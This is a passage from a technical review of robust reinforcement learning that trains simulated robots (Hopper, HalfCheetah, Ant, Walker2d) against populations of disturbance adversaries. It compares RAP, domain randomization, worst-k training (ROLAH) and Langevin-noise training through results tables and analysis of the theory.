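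The RAP paper labels the three difficult tests C, E and H. According to its description, C and E raise the friction of the robot's foot to 1.3 times its normal value, while H lowers it to 0.7 times. Test G also raises the foot's friction, yet its scores match those of the five easier tests. The results table lists H before G, out of alphabetical order, so the two labels are probably swapped. If so, the population-trained agents did well in every test with low foot friction and badly in every test with high foot friction.

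The simulator offers a likely reason why only the foot matters. When two surfaces touch, MuJoCo by default uses the higher of their two friction values, and the standard Hopper's foot starts with twice the floor's value. The foot therefore determines the grip even in a test that lowers its friction and raises the floor's. In practice, the eight tests come close to being two tests, one run five times and the other three. These are the averages for each group:

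| Hopper tests | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easier tests (low foot friction) | 420 | 1166 | 2192 | 2148 | 1608 |
| Three difficult tests (high foot friction) | 557 | 497 | 603 | 590 | 1683 |

Agents trained against three adversaries averaged 1598 overall, close to the 1636 for agents trained with domain randomization, but their scores varied much more between tests. The agents trained with domain randomization scored between 1560 and 1710 in every test, while the population-trained agents scored much higher than that with a slippery foot and much lower with a grippy one. If the designers had picked four tests of each kind instead of five slippery and three grippy, domain randomization would have led by about 250 points.

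RAP's developers don't discuss this split, but they point out that an adversary acting through the motors may be unable to imitate the changes in their tests. Extra grip at the foot could be one such change, although this wouldn't explain why the same adversaries prepared the agent so well for less grip.

The gain in the five easier tests is probably not due to chance. In test A, for example, agents trained against three adversaries scored 2210 (standard deviation 630), and agents trained against one scored 1170 (standard deviation 570). If those standard deviations describe variation among ten agents, the difference of 1040 is nearly four times its standard error, which is how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment. In test C, the difference is 120 and the standard error about 90, so it could easily be luck. The paper is not clear about whether its standard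 deviations describe variation between agents, between episodes or both, so these calculations are only a rough guide.

### Smaller gains on the HalfCheetah and the Ant

In all eight HalfCheetah tests, agents trained against five adversaries outscored those trained against one, by 390 to 970 points. This is less conclusive than eight separate experiments would be, because every test used the same ten agents. In seven of the eight tests, agents trained against three adversaries also outscored those trained against one.

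The population-trained agents also varied more. In test B, agents trained against five adversaries averaged 6880 with a standard deviation of 1090, while those trained against one averaged 5980 with a standard deviation of 290. An agent one standard deviation below the five-adversary average would score 5790, less than the average agent trained against one. A designer who can train several agents and keep the best would probably still prefer the population, but one who can train only one agent takes a bigger risk by using it.

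Training against a single adversary made almost no difference on this robot. Its small lead over training without one, 5664 to 5592, comes from test A, where agents trained without an adversary averaged 4400 with a standard deviation of 2160. On the other seven tests, agents trained against one adversary scored slightly lower on average.

The Ant's tests also fall into two groups, four in which every method scored more than 5200 and four in which every method scored less than 1400. In the easier four, agents trained against three adversaries scored about 4% higher than agents trained against one. In the harder four, agents trained against one adversary averaged 850, compared with 773 for three and 725 for five, but the standard deviations are often more than half as large as the scores. The developers write that a population improved robustness on every robot. For the Ant, the evidence is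 a 66-point holdout lead for agents trained against three adversaries, while those trained against five had no holdout lead.

### Why domain randomization failed on the HalfCheetah

In the RAP experiments, the domain randomization agents had an advantage because they trained on the same ranges of mass and friction used for validation. The other agents trained only at the robot's normal mass and friction. The RAP paper calls domain randomization an oracle because its agents have seen the test conditions in advance. As one would expect, it had the best validation scores on the Hopper (2662) and the Ant (6743).

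On the HalfCheetah, agents trained with domain randomization had the worst score, 3864, while agents trained with no variation scored 5659. A breakdown by mass and friction showed that the domain randomization agents did much better at the lowest friction values and much worse elsewhere. The developers suggest this is because domain randomization maximizes an average, which lets an agent do badly in some conditions in order to do well in others.

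That explanation is incomplete. The validation score is roughly the same average that domain randomization is meant to maximize, yet ordinary agents scored about 1800 points higher on it without being trained to maximize it. Training with domain randomization therefore failed to find policies that were much better by its own standard. The developers accept that optimization difficulties are partly to blame.

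The range itself looks like a poor choice. It ran from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal friction, so the agent never trained at the normal value, and in half of its episodes the friction was less than half of normal. When the developers trained new agents on a range from 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on the HalfCheetah too. The gap in the first table, 6406 for five adversaries against 3656 for domain randomization, is therefore mostly due to the badly chosen range.

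The best argument for a population is that it came fairly close to domain randomization on the Hopper and the Ant without a designer having to choose ranges of mass and friction. The RAP paper goes further and claims that adversarial methods don't have this kind of problem. But RAP also requires someone to choose a range, the limit on the adversary's action, and all of these experiments used ±0.25. Whether a poor choice of limit would do similar damage is an open question.

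Like the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, this one lacks a comparison with random disturbances. A constant push, drawn at random for each episode within the same ±0.25 limit, would also expose the agent to persistent disturbances from many directions. Some of the Hopper's gain might come from that variety rather than from training the adversaries to exploit weaknesses.

### Running RAP again with ten adversaries

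In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) independently tested RAP as a baseline for their own method, which trains the agent only on its most harmful adversaries. They gave RAP ten adversaries and ran it on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The adversaries applied forces to chosen points on the robot's body, as in the experiments of Pinto and colleagues.

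Dong and colleagues tested agents trained by TRPO and agents trained by PPO with no disturbance, with random noise altering the robot's actions, and with a fresh adversary trained against each agent. They repeated the adversary training with ten seeds. The scores are normalized, so they can't be compared with the rewards in the earlier tables.

| Robot and test | No adversary (TRPO) | One adversary (TRPO) | RAP (TRPO) | One adversary (PPO) | RAP (PPO) |
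|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Hopper, action noise | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Hopper, fresh adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah, action noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah, fresh adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
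| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Walker2d, action noise | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Walker2d, fresh adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Only the Hopper results with TRPO clearly support RAP. There, RAP beat training with a single adversary in all three tests, and its lead was largest against fresh adversaries, 0.70 to 0.54. With PPO, RAP did worse than single-adversary training in all three. It scored 0.68 against fresh adversaries, hardly better than the 0.65 of PPO agents trained with no adversary, while agents trained with a single adversary scored 0.88.

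On the other two robots, RAP and single-adversary training scored within 0.05 of each other against fresh adversaries. Differences this small mean little given how much the scores vary. On the HalfCheetah, RAP's scores against fresh adversaries had standard deviations of 0.36 with TRPO and 0.39 with PPO, larger than the scores themselves. On Walker2d with PPO, RAP's agents scored higher with action noise (0.99) than without it (0.90), probably because of imprecise measurements rather than any effect of the noise.

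The result for Walker2d with TRPO is the most worrying. RAP's undisturbed score was 0.43, half of what the other two kinds of training achieved, so its agents walked poorly even without an adversary. The standard deviation was only 0.02, which suggests that the failure was consistent across runs. A fresh adversary lowered RAP's score by just 0.09 and the single-adversary agents' score by 0.50. Measuring robustness by the size of the drop would therefore rank RAP far ahead, although both kinds of agent ended at 0.34. RAP's undisturbed score on the same robot with PPO was 0.90, so the failure isn't a general weakness of populations on Walker2d.

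Dong and colleagues say that training with adversaries improves performance even when nothing disturbs the robot. With TRPO, all the adversarial methods show this improvement on Hopper, but only their own method does on HalfCheetah, and none does on Walker2d.

### Why the two experiments disagree

One obvious difference is the form of the disturbance. RAP's developers had already suggested that a single adversary is more useful when its forces act at well-chosen points, which would leave less for a population to add. The Hopper results with PPO fit this idea, since a single adversary did very well. The TRPO results don't, because RAP did better even though the adversaries pushed on the same points. Switching from TRPO to PPO was enough to reverse the order of the two methods on the Hopper, so where the forces act can't be the whole explanation.

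The amount of data may matter more. Dong and colleagues list a batch size of 4000 time steps and 500 rounds of training, compared with 100,000 time steps and 700 rounds in the original experiments. The totals are 2 million and 70 million time steps. If ten adversaries share a batch of 4000, as in the original procedure, each gets about 400 time steps per round. In the original experiments, each adversary got about 33,000 in a population of three and about 20,000 in a population of five. Once the Hopper can stay upright for a full episode of 1000 steps, a batch of 4000 holds only four episodes, so at least six of the ten adversaries learn nothing in that round. The agent would then practice mostly against adversaries that had barely trained.

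The ten adversaries that Dong and colleagues used in their comparison may also have been too many for RAP. In RAP's own experiments on the Hopper, the holdout score was highest with three adversaries and tended to fall with larger populations, even when the batches were much larger. RAP's developers suspect that each adversary in a larger population gets too little data. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* offers another possible reason, that the adversaries are too similar for extra ones to add much.

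The two studies also differed in tuning. RAP's developers chose hyperparameters separately for each number of adversaries, whereas Dong and colleagues list a single set of values for all the methods and describe no search for them. A shared set can favor whichever method happens to suit those values, and that is unlikely to be a large population with a small batch. Dong and colleagues were also testing RAP as a rival to their own method, which had the higher average score in 17 of the 18 comparisons. This doesn't mean that they treated RAP unfairly, but researchers usually spend more effort on their own method, and RAP's developers had the same incentive when they trained their single-adversary baseline.

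Of these differences, Dong and colleagues isolated only the update method. Neither they nor RAP's developers trained the same population with both forms of disturbance, or with both small and large batches. A population's advantage was clearest on the Hopper in both experiments, so that robot would be the natural place to start such comparisons.

### Later comparisons leave populations out

Recent work on robust training has done little to settle the disagreement, because several papers that could have retested RAP left it out. Lee and Lee (2026) cite RAP but don't run it. They compare their method with six others, including RARL and the action-replacement method of Tessler and colleagues. On the double pendulum, RARL had the lowest cost of those six at forces of 4 and 6, the largest forces in their tables. An ordinary single adversary is therefore still a competitive baseline on some tasks.

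*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) also starts from RARL and compares its new method with three of RARL's successors on four simulated control tasks. One successor, MixedNE-LD, adds random noise to the training updates to help the two networks escape poor solutions. Another, CAT, changes the adversary's strength during training on a hand-set schedule. Every method trains a single adversary, so the comparison does not include a population.

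The widest comparison comes from the software library *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which puts 17 robust training methods behind a common interface and tests them under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. It includes RARL and domain randomization, but no method that trains against a population of adversaries. On average, the robust methods did better than standard training, although both got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. RAP's gains under changed friction are therefore weak evidence that it would bring similar gains under, say, delayed motor commands or faulty sensors.

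Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) changed their approach in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, replacing the search for one worst adversary with a search for the worst probability distribution over adversaries. They train the agent to raise its lowest rewards under that distribution, rather than its average reward, and report better robustness than existing methods. This keeps RAP's central idea that an agent should prepare for many possible adversaries, but no longer counts them equally.

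## Why would several adversaries help if the worst one decides the outcome?

On paper, RAP's objective has the same solution however many adversaries it includes. Take a fixed agent π, and let J(π, ν) be its expected reward against adversary ν. Each adversary appears in only one term of RAP's average, so minimizing the average means minimizing each term separately:

min over ν₁, …, νₙ:  (1/n) Σᵢ J(π, νᵢ)  =  (1/n) Σᵢ [ min over νᵢ:  J(π, νᵢ) ]  =  min over ν:  J(π, ν)

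The last step works because all the adversaries choose from the same set of policies. Each of the n terms therefore has the same minimum, and averaging those minimums gives the same value. This is the ordinary single-adversary objective, so the agent that does best against one perfect adversary also does best against n of them.

Dong and colleagues prove a matching result for the lowest reward in the population rather than the average. A population of any size can include the worst permitted adversary and nothing worse, so the lowest possible reward doesn't depend on the population's size. They conclude that a population helps the optimization process rather than changing the final solution. Their Hopper results fit this conclusion. RAP did better than single-adversary training when the update method was TRPO and worse when it was PPO, although the update method doesn't change the exact solution.

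That leaves open how a population helps the optimization. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, the paper that introduced RAP, acknowledges that it has no compelling theory of why several adversaries help.

### When an adversary needs a mixed strategy

The derivation assumes that the adversaries move second, after the agent's policy is fixed, and can train against it for as long as they like. An adversary in that position gains nothing from a mixed strategy. The agent's reward against a mixture is a weighted average of its rewards against the policies in it, so always playing the most harmful of those policies reduces the agent's reward at least as much.

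In the simultaneous game, where each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, the adversary does need a mixture, because the agent may be prepared for any single policy. The coin toss in the wind example is such a mixture.

Real training is between the two. RAP updates the agent and its adversaries at the same time, so neither side gets to respond to the other's final policy. A population can then settle where a single adversary can't. Suppose two of three adversaries blow from the north and one from the south. The agent then meets a north wind in two thirds of its episodes, and walking carefully is still its best response. Against a careful walker, no adversary gains by changing direction, but none loses either, so the split can drift until the agent starts bracing again and adversaries can gain by favoring one direction.

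### What several adversaries could change during training

One explanation for RAP's gains is therefore that the population approximates the mixed strategy an adversary would use in the simultaneous game. If so, a population should help most on robots that can fail in several ways, and extra adversaries should stop helping once the existing ones cover those failures. The approximation is also coarse, because three equally likely adversaries can only produce probabilities that are multiples of one third. They can't produce a mixture with a north wind in 10% of episodes, for example. On the Hopper, the benefit peaked at three adversaries, which is consistent with this explanation. But larger populations also left each adversary with less data, which could also explain the peak.

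A population may also make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong, as the RAP paper suggests. An adversary's training can get stuck at a poor solution, and training several from different random starting points gives more chances to find a good one. If each adversary independently had a 20% chance of becoming strong, the chance of getting at least one strong adversary would be 49% with three and 89% with ten. However, RAP gives the strong one no special role, so the agent meets it no more often than the others. This argument therefore better supports methods that pick out the most harmful adversaries.

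A population might also slow the cycle in which each side switches to counter the other. If a lone adversary switches from a north wind to a south wind, the chance of a north wind drops from 100% to zero, but if only one of three switches, the chance drops by a third and the agent has less to unlearn. This works only if the adversaries switch at different times. They all face the same agent and have the same incentive to switch, so any difference in timing has to come from differences in their weights and in the episodes they played.

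Schott and colleagues describe Neural Fictitious Self-Play, a way to steady a single adversary. One network learns the best response to the agent, a second learns to imitate the first network's past actions, and the rollouts use a mixture of the two. They report that this reduces cycling, and researchers have used it alongside RARL to train driving agents. In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues set out conditions under which training against multiple opponents makes an agent improve steadily. RAP's developers ask whether their games meet these conditions, but the answer is unknown.

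The remaining explanation is that averaging makes training easier. The adversaries in a population are rarely equally strong, so the agent's average opponent is milder than its worst one. Dong and colleagues believe this accounts for part of RAP's success, because an agent that prepares only for the worst case can become too cautious. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a related reason to avoid very strong adversaries. In its comparison, standard training tended to find policies that earned high rewards but were easy to attack, while adversarial training found more robust policies with lower rewards. The paper attributes this difference to the strongest adversaries, which make it much harder for gradient updates to find a good policy.

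This softening lasts only while the adversaries are imperfect. If every member of the population had reached the worst case, the population would be no milder than a single perfect adversary. The softening also doesn't explain the swap test very well, because an agent trained against a milder north wind would still learn nothing about wind from the south.

The last two effects that Dong and colleagues rely on, stronger adversaries and a milder average, work against each other. Their 2025 paper treats them as answers to separate problems. An agent's training can be over-optimistic because the worst case is hard to find, and over-pessimistic because the set of permitted adversaries may include unrealistic ones. Researchers could measure which effect is larger in RAP with a fairly small experiment, by freezing an agent partway through training and comparing its rewards against a lone adversary,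 the strongest member of a population and the population as a whole.

### A mixed strategy without a population

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) look for a mixed strategy with only one agent and one adversary. They call their method MixedNE-LD, for "mixed Nash equilibrium via Langevin dynamics". A Nash equilibrium is the kind of stable pair described earlier, and "mixed" means that both players may randomize.

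Let θ be the weights of the agent's network and ω the weights of the adversary's. Instead of searching for one best θ and one best ω, they search for a probability distribution over each:

max over p, min over q:  E_{θ∼p} E_{ω∼q} [ J(θ, ω) ]

Here p is a distribution over all possible settings of the agent's weights, and q is a distribution over all possible settings of the adversary's. Training on the weights directly can get stuck because J can have many peaks and valleys. The average of J is a much simpler function of the probabilities, because doubling a setting's probability doubles its contribution. But each distribution covers infinitely many settings, so no computer can store or optimize it exactly.

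The method therefore tries to draw samples from the distributions. It does so with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient update. For the agent, the update is

θ ← θ + η ∇J + √(2η) ε ξ

where ∇J is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, η is the step size, ε sets the strength of the noise, and ξ is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve for each weight. Without the noise, the weights climb to a nearby peak and stay there. With it they keep wandering, but they spend more time where the reward is high. If the objective stayed fixed and the steps were small, a long record of the weights would approximate a set of samples from a definite probability distribution. The adversary's update is the same except that it moves towards lower reward.

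In each round, the agent takes one or more noisy steps against the current adversary, and the adversary takes the same number against the current agent. The program keeps a running average of each network's weights over these steps, in which the newest sample counts for 90%. It then sets each network's weights to 10% of their old value plus 90% of this average before the next round. It discards the individual samples, so training ends with a single agent and a single adversary.

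This shortcut takes little compute, but the result can behave very differently from the mixture it is meant to represent. Suppose an adversary had a single weight, with +1 producing a north wind and −1 a south wind. Averaging the two weights gives 0, which produces no wind, whereas choosing between them by coin toss would produce a strong wind in every episode.

The published settings limit the mixture further. Each side takes only one step per round for about the first 69,000 rounds, so each of those rounds adds only one new sample to the average. By the time the number of steps rises to two, the noise has shrunk to about 1/32 of its starting strength. In practice, the procedure looks more like ordinary gradient training with temporary noise than like training against a broad mixture of adversaries.

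### Escaping a trap in a two-number game

Kamalaruban and colleagues first demonstrate the method on games in which each player controls one number. In one of them, the agent chooses θ to maximize the following reward and the adversary chooses ω to minimize it:

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, where the reward is 0 and neither player can gain by moving alone. But the gradients also vanish wherever θω = 0.5, so ordinary training stops at those points though they aren't equilibria. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that continuous gradient training gets trapped on this curve whenever it starts with θω above 0.5. An idealized version of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the reward, does no better because it keeps θω at its starting value.

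With noisy updates, two steps from a point on the curve provably reduce θω on average. With a step size of 0.1 and θ and ω both starting at about 0.71, the formula gives a drop from 0.5 to about 0.49. This moves the players only slightly off the curve, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they reach the equilibrium, although they do escape the trap in the plotted simulations.

The example shows little about mixed strategies, because its mixed equilibrium is the same fixed pair of zeros. Noise helps here by moving the players away from a bad stopping point. Kamalaruban and colleagues say they aim to make training more stable, and they leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a fixed one.

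### The robot experiments

Kamalaruban and colleagues then tested the method on eight MuJoCo tasks, including Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant, a humanoid and pole-balancing. They used the blending game of Tessler and colleagues with a strength of 0.1. Each method trained for 500,000 time steps with each of five seeds. The two baselines, ordinary gradient training and Extra-Adam, used the same game but added no noise to the weight updates. Extra-Adam looks one step ahead before each update.

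Kamalaruban and colleagues trained the agents at normal mass and friction, then tested them at other values with no adversary. They report that MixedNE-LD was more robust than both baselines and succeeded at pole-balancing, where the earlier method had failed. They show the rewards only as graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They also searched 24 combinations of noise settings for their own method on each task and only six for each baseline, which gave their method more chances to score well by luck.

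*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, where reviewers raised other objections. One pointed out that MixedNE-LD seemed to do worse in some experiments, asked why the comparison left out RARL, and wanted tests with changes that an adversary acting through the motors couldn't imitate. Another noticed that MixedNE-LD's advantage seemed smaller when all the methods used TD3, a stronger learning algorithm than the one in the main experiments. A third found the two-number games too artificial to support conclusions about reinforcement learning in general.

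Kamalaruban and colleagues set the adversary's strength to zero and trained the agent alone, with one noisy step per round. In their tests, this agent was about as robust as agents trained with an adversary but no noise, and sometimes more so. At least part of the method's benefit must therefore come from the noise.

The proposed explanation relies on the distribution that the noisy updates would sample in this case, in which the probability of a setting θ is proportional to exp(J(θ)/λ). The smaller the constant λ, the more strongly the sampler favors high rewards. With λ at 100, for example, a setting with a reward of 1,000 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a reward of 900. A broad hill contains many more good settings than a narrow peak, so the sampler tends to spend more time on the hill. An agent there loses little if its weights change slightly. It is less obvious that such an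 agent should also cope with a heavier torso, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

MixedNE-LD is therefore weak evidence that RAP works by approximating a mixed strategy. It supports the broader idea that robustness depends on how training moves through the possible policies, as the collapse of RAP's objective also implies. Kamalaruban and colleagues didn't compare their method with a population of adversaries, so their results don't show whether noise could replace one.

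### One adversary with a random input

The RAP paper proposes a more direct test of whether a population would lose its advantage if a single adversary could represent a mixed strategy. For example, the adversary could receive a random number as an extra input, drawn before each episode and hidden from the agent. It could then learn to blow from the north when the number is positive and from the south when it is negative.

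The input number has to stay the same for the whole episode so that the gusts don't cancel out. For a close comparison with a population of three, the input could take three equally likely values, and both versions could use the same total number of time steps.

If the single adversary matched the population, separate networks would be unnecessary, and the mixed-strategy explanation would look much stronger. It still wouldn't be proven, because the single network learns from every episode, while a population divides the episodes among its members. If the single adversary did not match the population, the result would be even harder to interpret, because the adversary might have learned to ignore its input number. Its objective also collapses, since the same worst response to a fixed agent is optimal for every value of the input, so the reward gives it no reason to use the number. Anyone running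 the test would need to check that the adversary's pushes actually change with the input.

A designer could test the other explanations in a similar way, by making changes to training that each keep a single adversary in the agent's episodes. The designer could then compare the resulting agents with RAP's by training new adversaries against all of them.

| If a population helps because... | ...this change to single-adversary training should help about as much |
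|---|---|
| it approximates a mixed strategy | Give the adversary a random input that stays fixed for each episode |
| one of its members is likely to be strong | Train several adversaries against the current agent and use only the most harmful one |
| it slows the cycle of responses | Make the adversary change more slowly, or mix in its past behavior |
| it makes the average disturbance milder | Lower the limit on the adversary's force |

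Nobody appears to have published the random-input test for disturbance adversaries. Shen and How's implicit ensemble comes close, but only for games between players.

In *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, Ahuja (2026) studies an adversary that acts only before the episode, by choosing the probabilities of hidden starting conditions. The agent then acts without knowing which condition it got, like a walker who doesn't know the wind. Ahuja proves a minimax result for this setting and tests the approach on Battleship, where the hidden condition doesn't react to the agent's moves. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a randomized adversary because agents often overfit to the disturbances they train with. Their adversary interferes with what a team of agents observes,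 rather than with a robot's movements.

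## Should the policy train on the average adversary or on the worst ones?

RAP samples every adversary equally often. If nine out of ten adversaries are harmless, the agent spends about 90% of its episodes on disturbances it can already handle, and a weakness that only the tenth adversary exploits has little effect on the average reward.

Training only against the most harmful adversary solves that problem but can make the agent too cautious. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller that has to give up performance in realistic conditions to improve in the physically impossible ones its adversary can create. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* that methods built for the worst case often do worse when attacks are weak or absent.

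A compromise is to train on the few most harmful adversaries. The hypothetical rewards below, for three agents facing the same four adversaries, show how much the choice can matter.

| Agent | A | B | C | D | Average of all four | Average of the two lowest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 1000 | 3000 | 3000 | 1800 | 600 | 200 |
| Balanced | 600 | 900 | 2500 | 2600 | 1650 | 750 | 600 |
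| Cautious | 700 | 700 | 1200 | 1200 | 950 | 700 | 700 |

The fast agent has the best average reward, although it does very badly against adversary A. The cautious agent has the highest worst-case reward, but it earns only 100 points more than the balanced agent against A and less than half as much against C and D. The balanced agent ranks first only when each agent is scored on its two lowest rewards.

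### Training on the worst k

Dong and colleagues call their method ROLAH, for "robust reinforcement learning with adversarial herds". It keeps m adversaries but trains on only the k that currently do the most damage. Each round has four steps:

1. The program runs the agent against all m adversaries and estimates its average reward against each.
2. It updates the k adversaries that left the agent with the lowest rewards and leaves the others unchanged.
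3. It runs the agent against all m adversaries again, because the updates may have changed the ranking.
4. It picks the worst k from the new ranking, collects the same number of episodes against each, and updates the agent on all of these episodes together.

If R₍₁₎ is the agent's lowest average reward against any adversary, R₍₂₎ the second lowest and so on, the agent's training aims to raise

(1/k) (R₍₁₎ + R₍₂₎ + … + R₍ₖ₎)

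Averaging over the worst k of m adversaries gives RAP's uniform average when k = m and the worst case when k = 1. In between, it is a *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst fraction of possible outcomes. The fraction here is k/m, so training on the worst three of ten adversaries uses the worst 30%. Each outcome is an average over many episodes, so a rare fall that happens equally often against every adversary has little influence on how the adversaries rank.

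Like the size of the population, the choice of k matters only because real training leaves the adversaries imperfect and some stronger than others.

*EPOpt* (2016) had already used the same measure without a learned adversary. It draws simulator settings at random and trains the agent on the worst fraction of the episodes. In one experiment, the first 100 updates used every episode and the next 100 used only the worst ones. When this second phase used the worst 5% instead of the worst 30%, the agent's average reward on a grid of test conditions fell from 3121 to 2889, but its 5th-percentile reward rose from 1461 to 1662.

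A smaller fraction wasn't better in every respect. The 10th percentile was highest, at 2848, when training used the worst 10% of episodes, and fell to 2633 with the worst 5%. Each update started from 240 episodes, so training on the worst 5% left only 12 to learn from. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also uses CVaR, addresses the shortage of bad episodes by training a generative model to produce them.

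### Results with ten adversaries

Dong and colleagues also trained agents on the worst three of ten adversaries in their RAP experiments. The table compares these agents' scores with those of agents trained on one adversary or with RAP in the hardest test, against fresh adversaries.

| Robot and update method | One adversary | RAP | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
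| HalfCheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Worst-k training beat RAP in every row, by 0.14 to 0.34. The evidence is stronger with TRPO than with PPO. If the published spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, the three TRPO leads are 2 to 3.5 times their standard errors. With PPO, the lead on Hopper is about twice its standard error, and the other two leads are only slightly larger than their standard errors.

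On the Hopper with PPO, worst-k training did no better than training against a single adversary. The two methods tied at 0.97 without a disturbance. The single adversary led by 0.94 to 0.88 with random noise in the actions and by 0.88 to 0.87 against fresh adversaries. Across all 18 combinations of robot, test and update method, worst-k training beat the single adversary 13 times, tied three times and lost twice.

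Training on the worst three adversaries also didn't seem to make the agents too cautious. Without a disturbance, they never scored lower than agents trained with RAP or a single adversary. Dong and colleagues also varied the robot's mass and friction, and describe clear gains on the Hopper and HalfCheetah and competitive results on Walker2d. On the Hopper, performance dropped by similar amounts whether mass and friction were above or below their training values, which wasn't true of RAP.

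The methods may have used different amounts of data in this comparison. Worst-k training runs the agent against all ten adversaries twice per round just to rank them, and the paper doesn't specify whether its batch size includes these extra episodes. If it doesn't, some of worst-k training's lead over RAP could come from the additional simulated experience.

Hsu and Pajic (2024), in *Robust Control via Adversarial Training*, present a later version of the method, called ROSE, and test it on five MuJoCo tasks. They report that it outperformed the rival method M2TD3 in most tests with disturbances, even though M2TD3 knew in advance which physical parameters were uncertain. They also note that a group of adversaries brings no obvious improvement when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions instead of a continuous range. Most robot motors take continuous commands, but this limits the method's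 use elsewhere.

### Which adversaries should learn?

Worst-k training differs from RAP in two main ways. The agent trains on only a few adversaries, and only those few learn. Dong and colleagues tested the second difference on the Hopper by updating all ten adversaries in every round. The score against fresh adversaries fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the undisturbed score fell from 0.95 to 0.86.

They see this result as consistent with RAP's weaker scores. However, the agent in both versions trains on the worst three adversaries, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent should train on the average or on the worst. Adding RAP's Hopper score with TRPO shows which combination is missing:

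| | Only the worst three learn | All ten learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trains on the worst three | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Agent trains on all ten | Not tested | 0.70 (RAP) |

When all ten adversaries learned, the agent that trained on the worst three scored 0.07 lower than the one that trained on all ten. That difference is about one standard error, so it may be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that training an agent on the worst adversaries is enough to make it more robust. Most of ROLAH's lead on this robot could come from not updating the milder adversaries.

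Updating only the worst three adversaries, rather than all ten, might help for at least two reasons. An adversary that isn't updated keeps pushing in its old way, so if the agent forgets how to handle it, that adversary returns to the worst three and the agent practices against it again. Updating all ten could also make the worst three stronger, perhaps too strong for the agent to learn from. Dong and colleagues were surprised to find that the agent trained with all ten updated did badly even against the worst adversary from its own training, which fits the second reason better.

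The ranking might also reduce the population to three adversaries in practice. All ten start with random weights, and the first three to receive updates should soon do more damage than the other seven, which may then stay out of the worst three for the rest of the run. Dong and colleagues don't report how often the ranking changed, so it is unclear how many of the ten ever learned.

### Can a few adversaries cover the worst case?

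Dong and colleagues justify small populations with two theorems about fixed adversaries. In the first, the distance between two adversaries is the largest difference, over all possible agents, between an agent's reward against one and its reward against the other. Suppose a designer keeps adding adversaries that are more than ε from every one already collected, until none remain. Every permitted adversary is then within ε of one in the collection. For any agent, the most harmful adversary in the collection therefore does damage within ε of the worst that any permitted adversary could do.

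According to the theorem, the collection also has at least r/ε members, where r is an upper limit on the distance between any two adversaries. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1 and ε set to 0.1, that means at least ten. Dong and colleagues conclude that the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, but that doesn't follow from a lower bound, because the true number may be far higher. For example, about ten evenly spaced strengths might cover the range if adversaries differed only in the strength of a north wind, but if they differed in six independent ways, ten values for each would make a million combinations.

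Even the lower bound isn't always true. If the rules permit only two adversaries, 100 points apart, and ε is 1, the complete collection has two members, but the theorem requires at least 100.

The second theorem fixes one agent and draws adversaries at random. Let p be the probability that a random adversary is near-worst, meaning that its damage is within ε of the maximum. The probability that m independent draws all miss is (1 − p)ᵐ. To find a near-worst adversary with probability 1 − δ, the designer therefore needs

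m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

If p, the fraction of random adversaries that are near-worst, is 0.01, it takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Ten draws would include one less than 10% of the time. For ten draws to give a 95% chance, about 26% of random adversaries would have to be near-worst.

The theorem avoids such large numbers by assuming that p is at least proportional to ε. This is reasonable when adversaries differ in only one way, but p usually shrinks much faster when they differ in several. Suppose an adversary has one setting and is near-worst when that setting falls in a particular tenth of its range. Then p is 0.1, and 29 draws are enough. If six independent settings must each fall in a particular tenth, p is one in a million, and the designer needs about three million draws. The adversaries in these experiments are networks with more than 130,000 weights. Many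 combinations of weights produce similar pushes, so the weight count exaggerates the problem, but the assumption still doesn't account for how many ways adversaries can differ.

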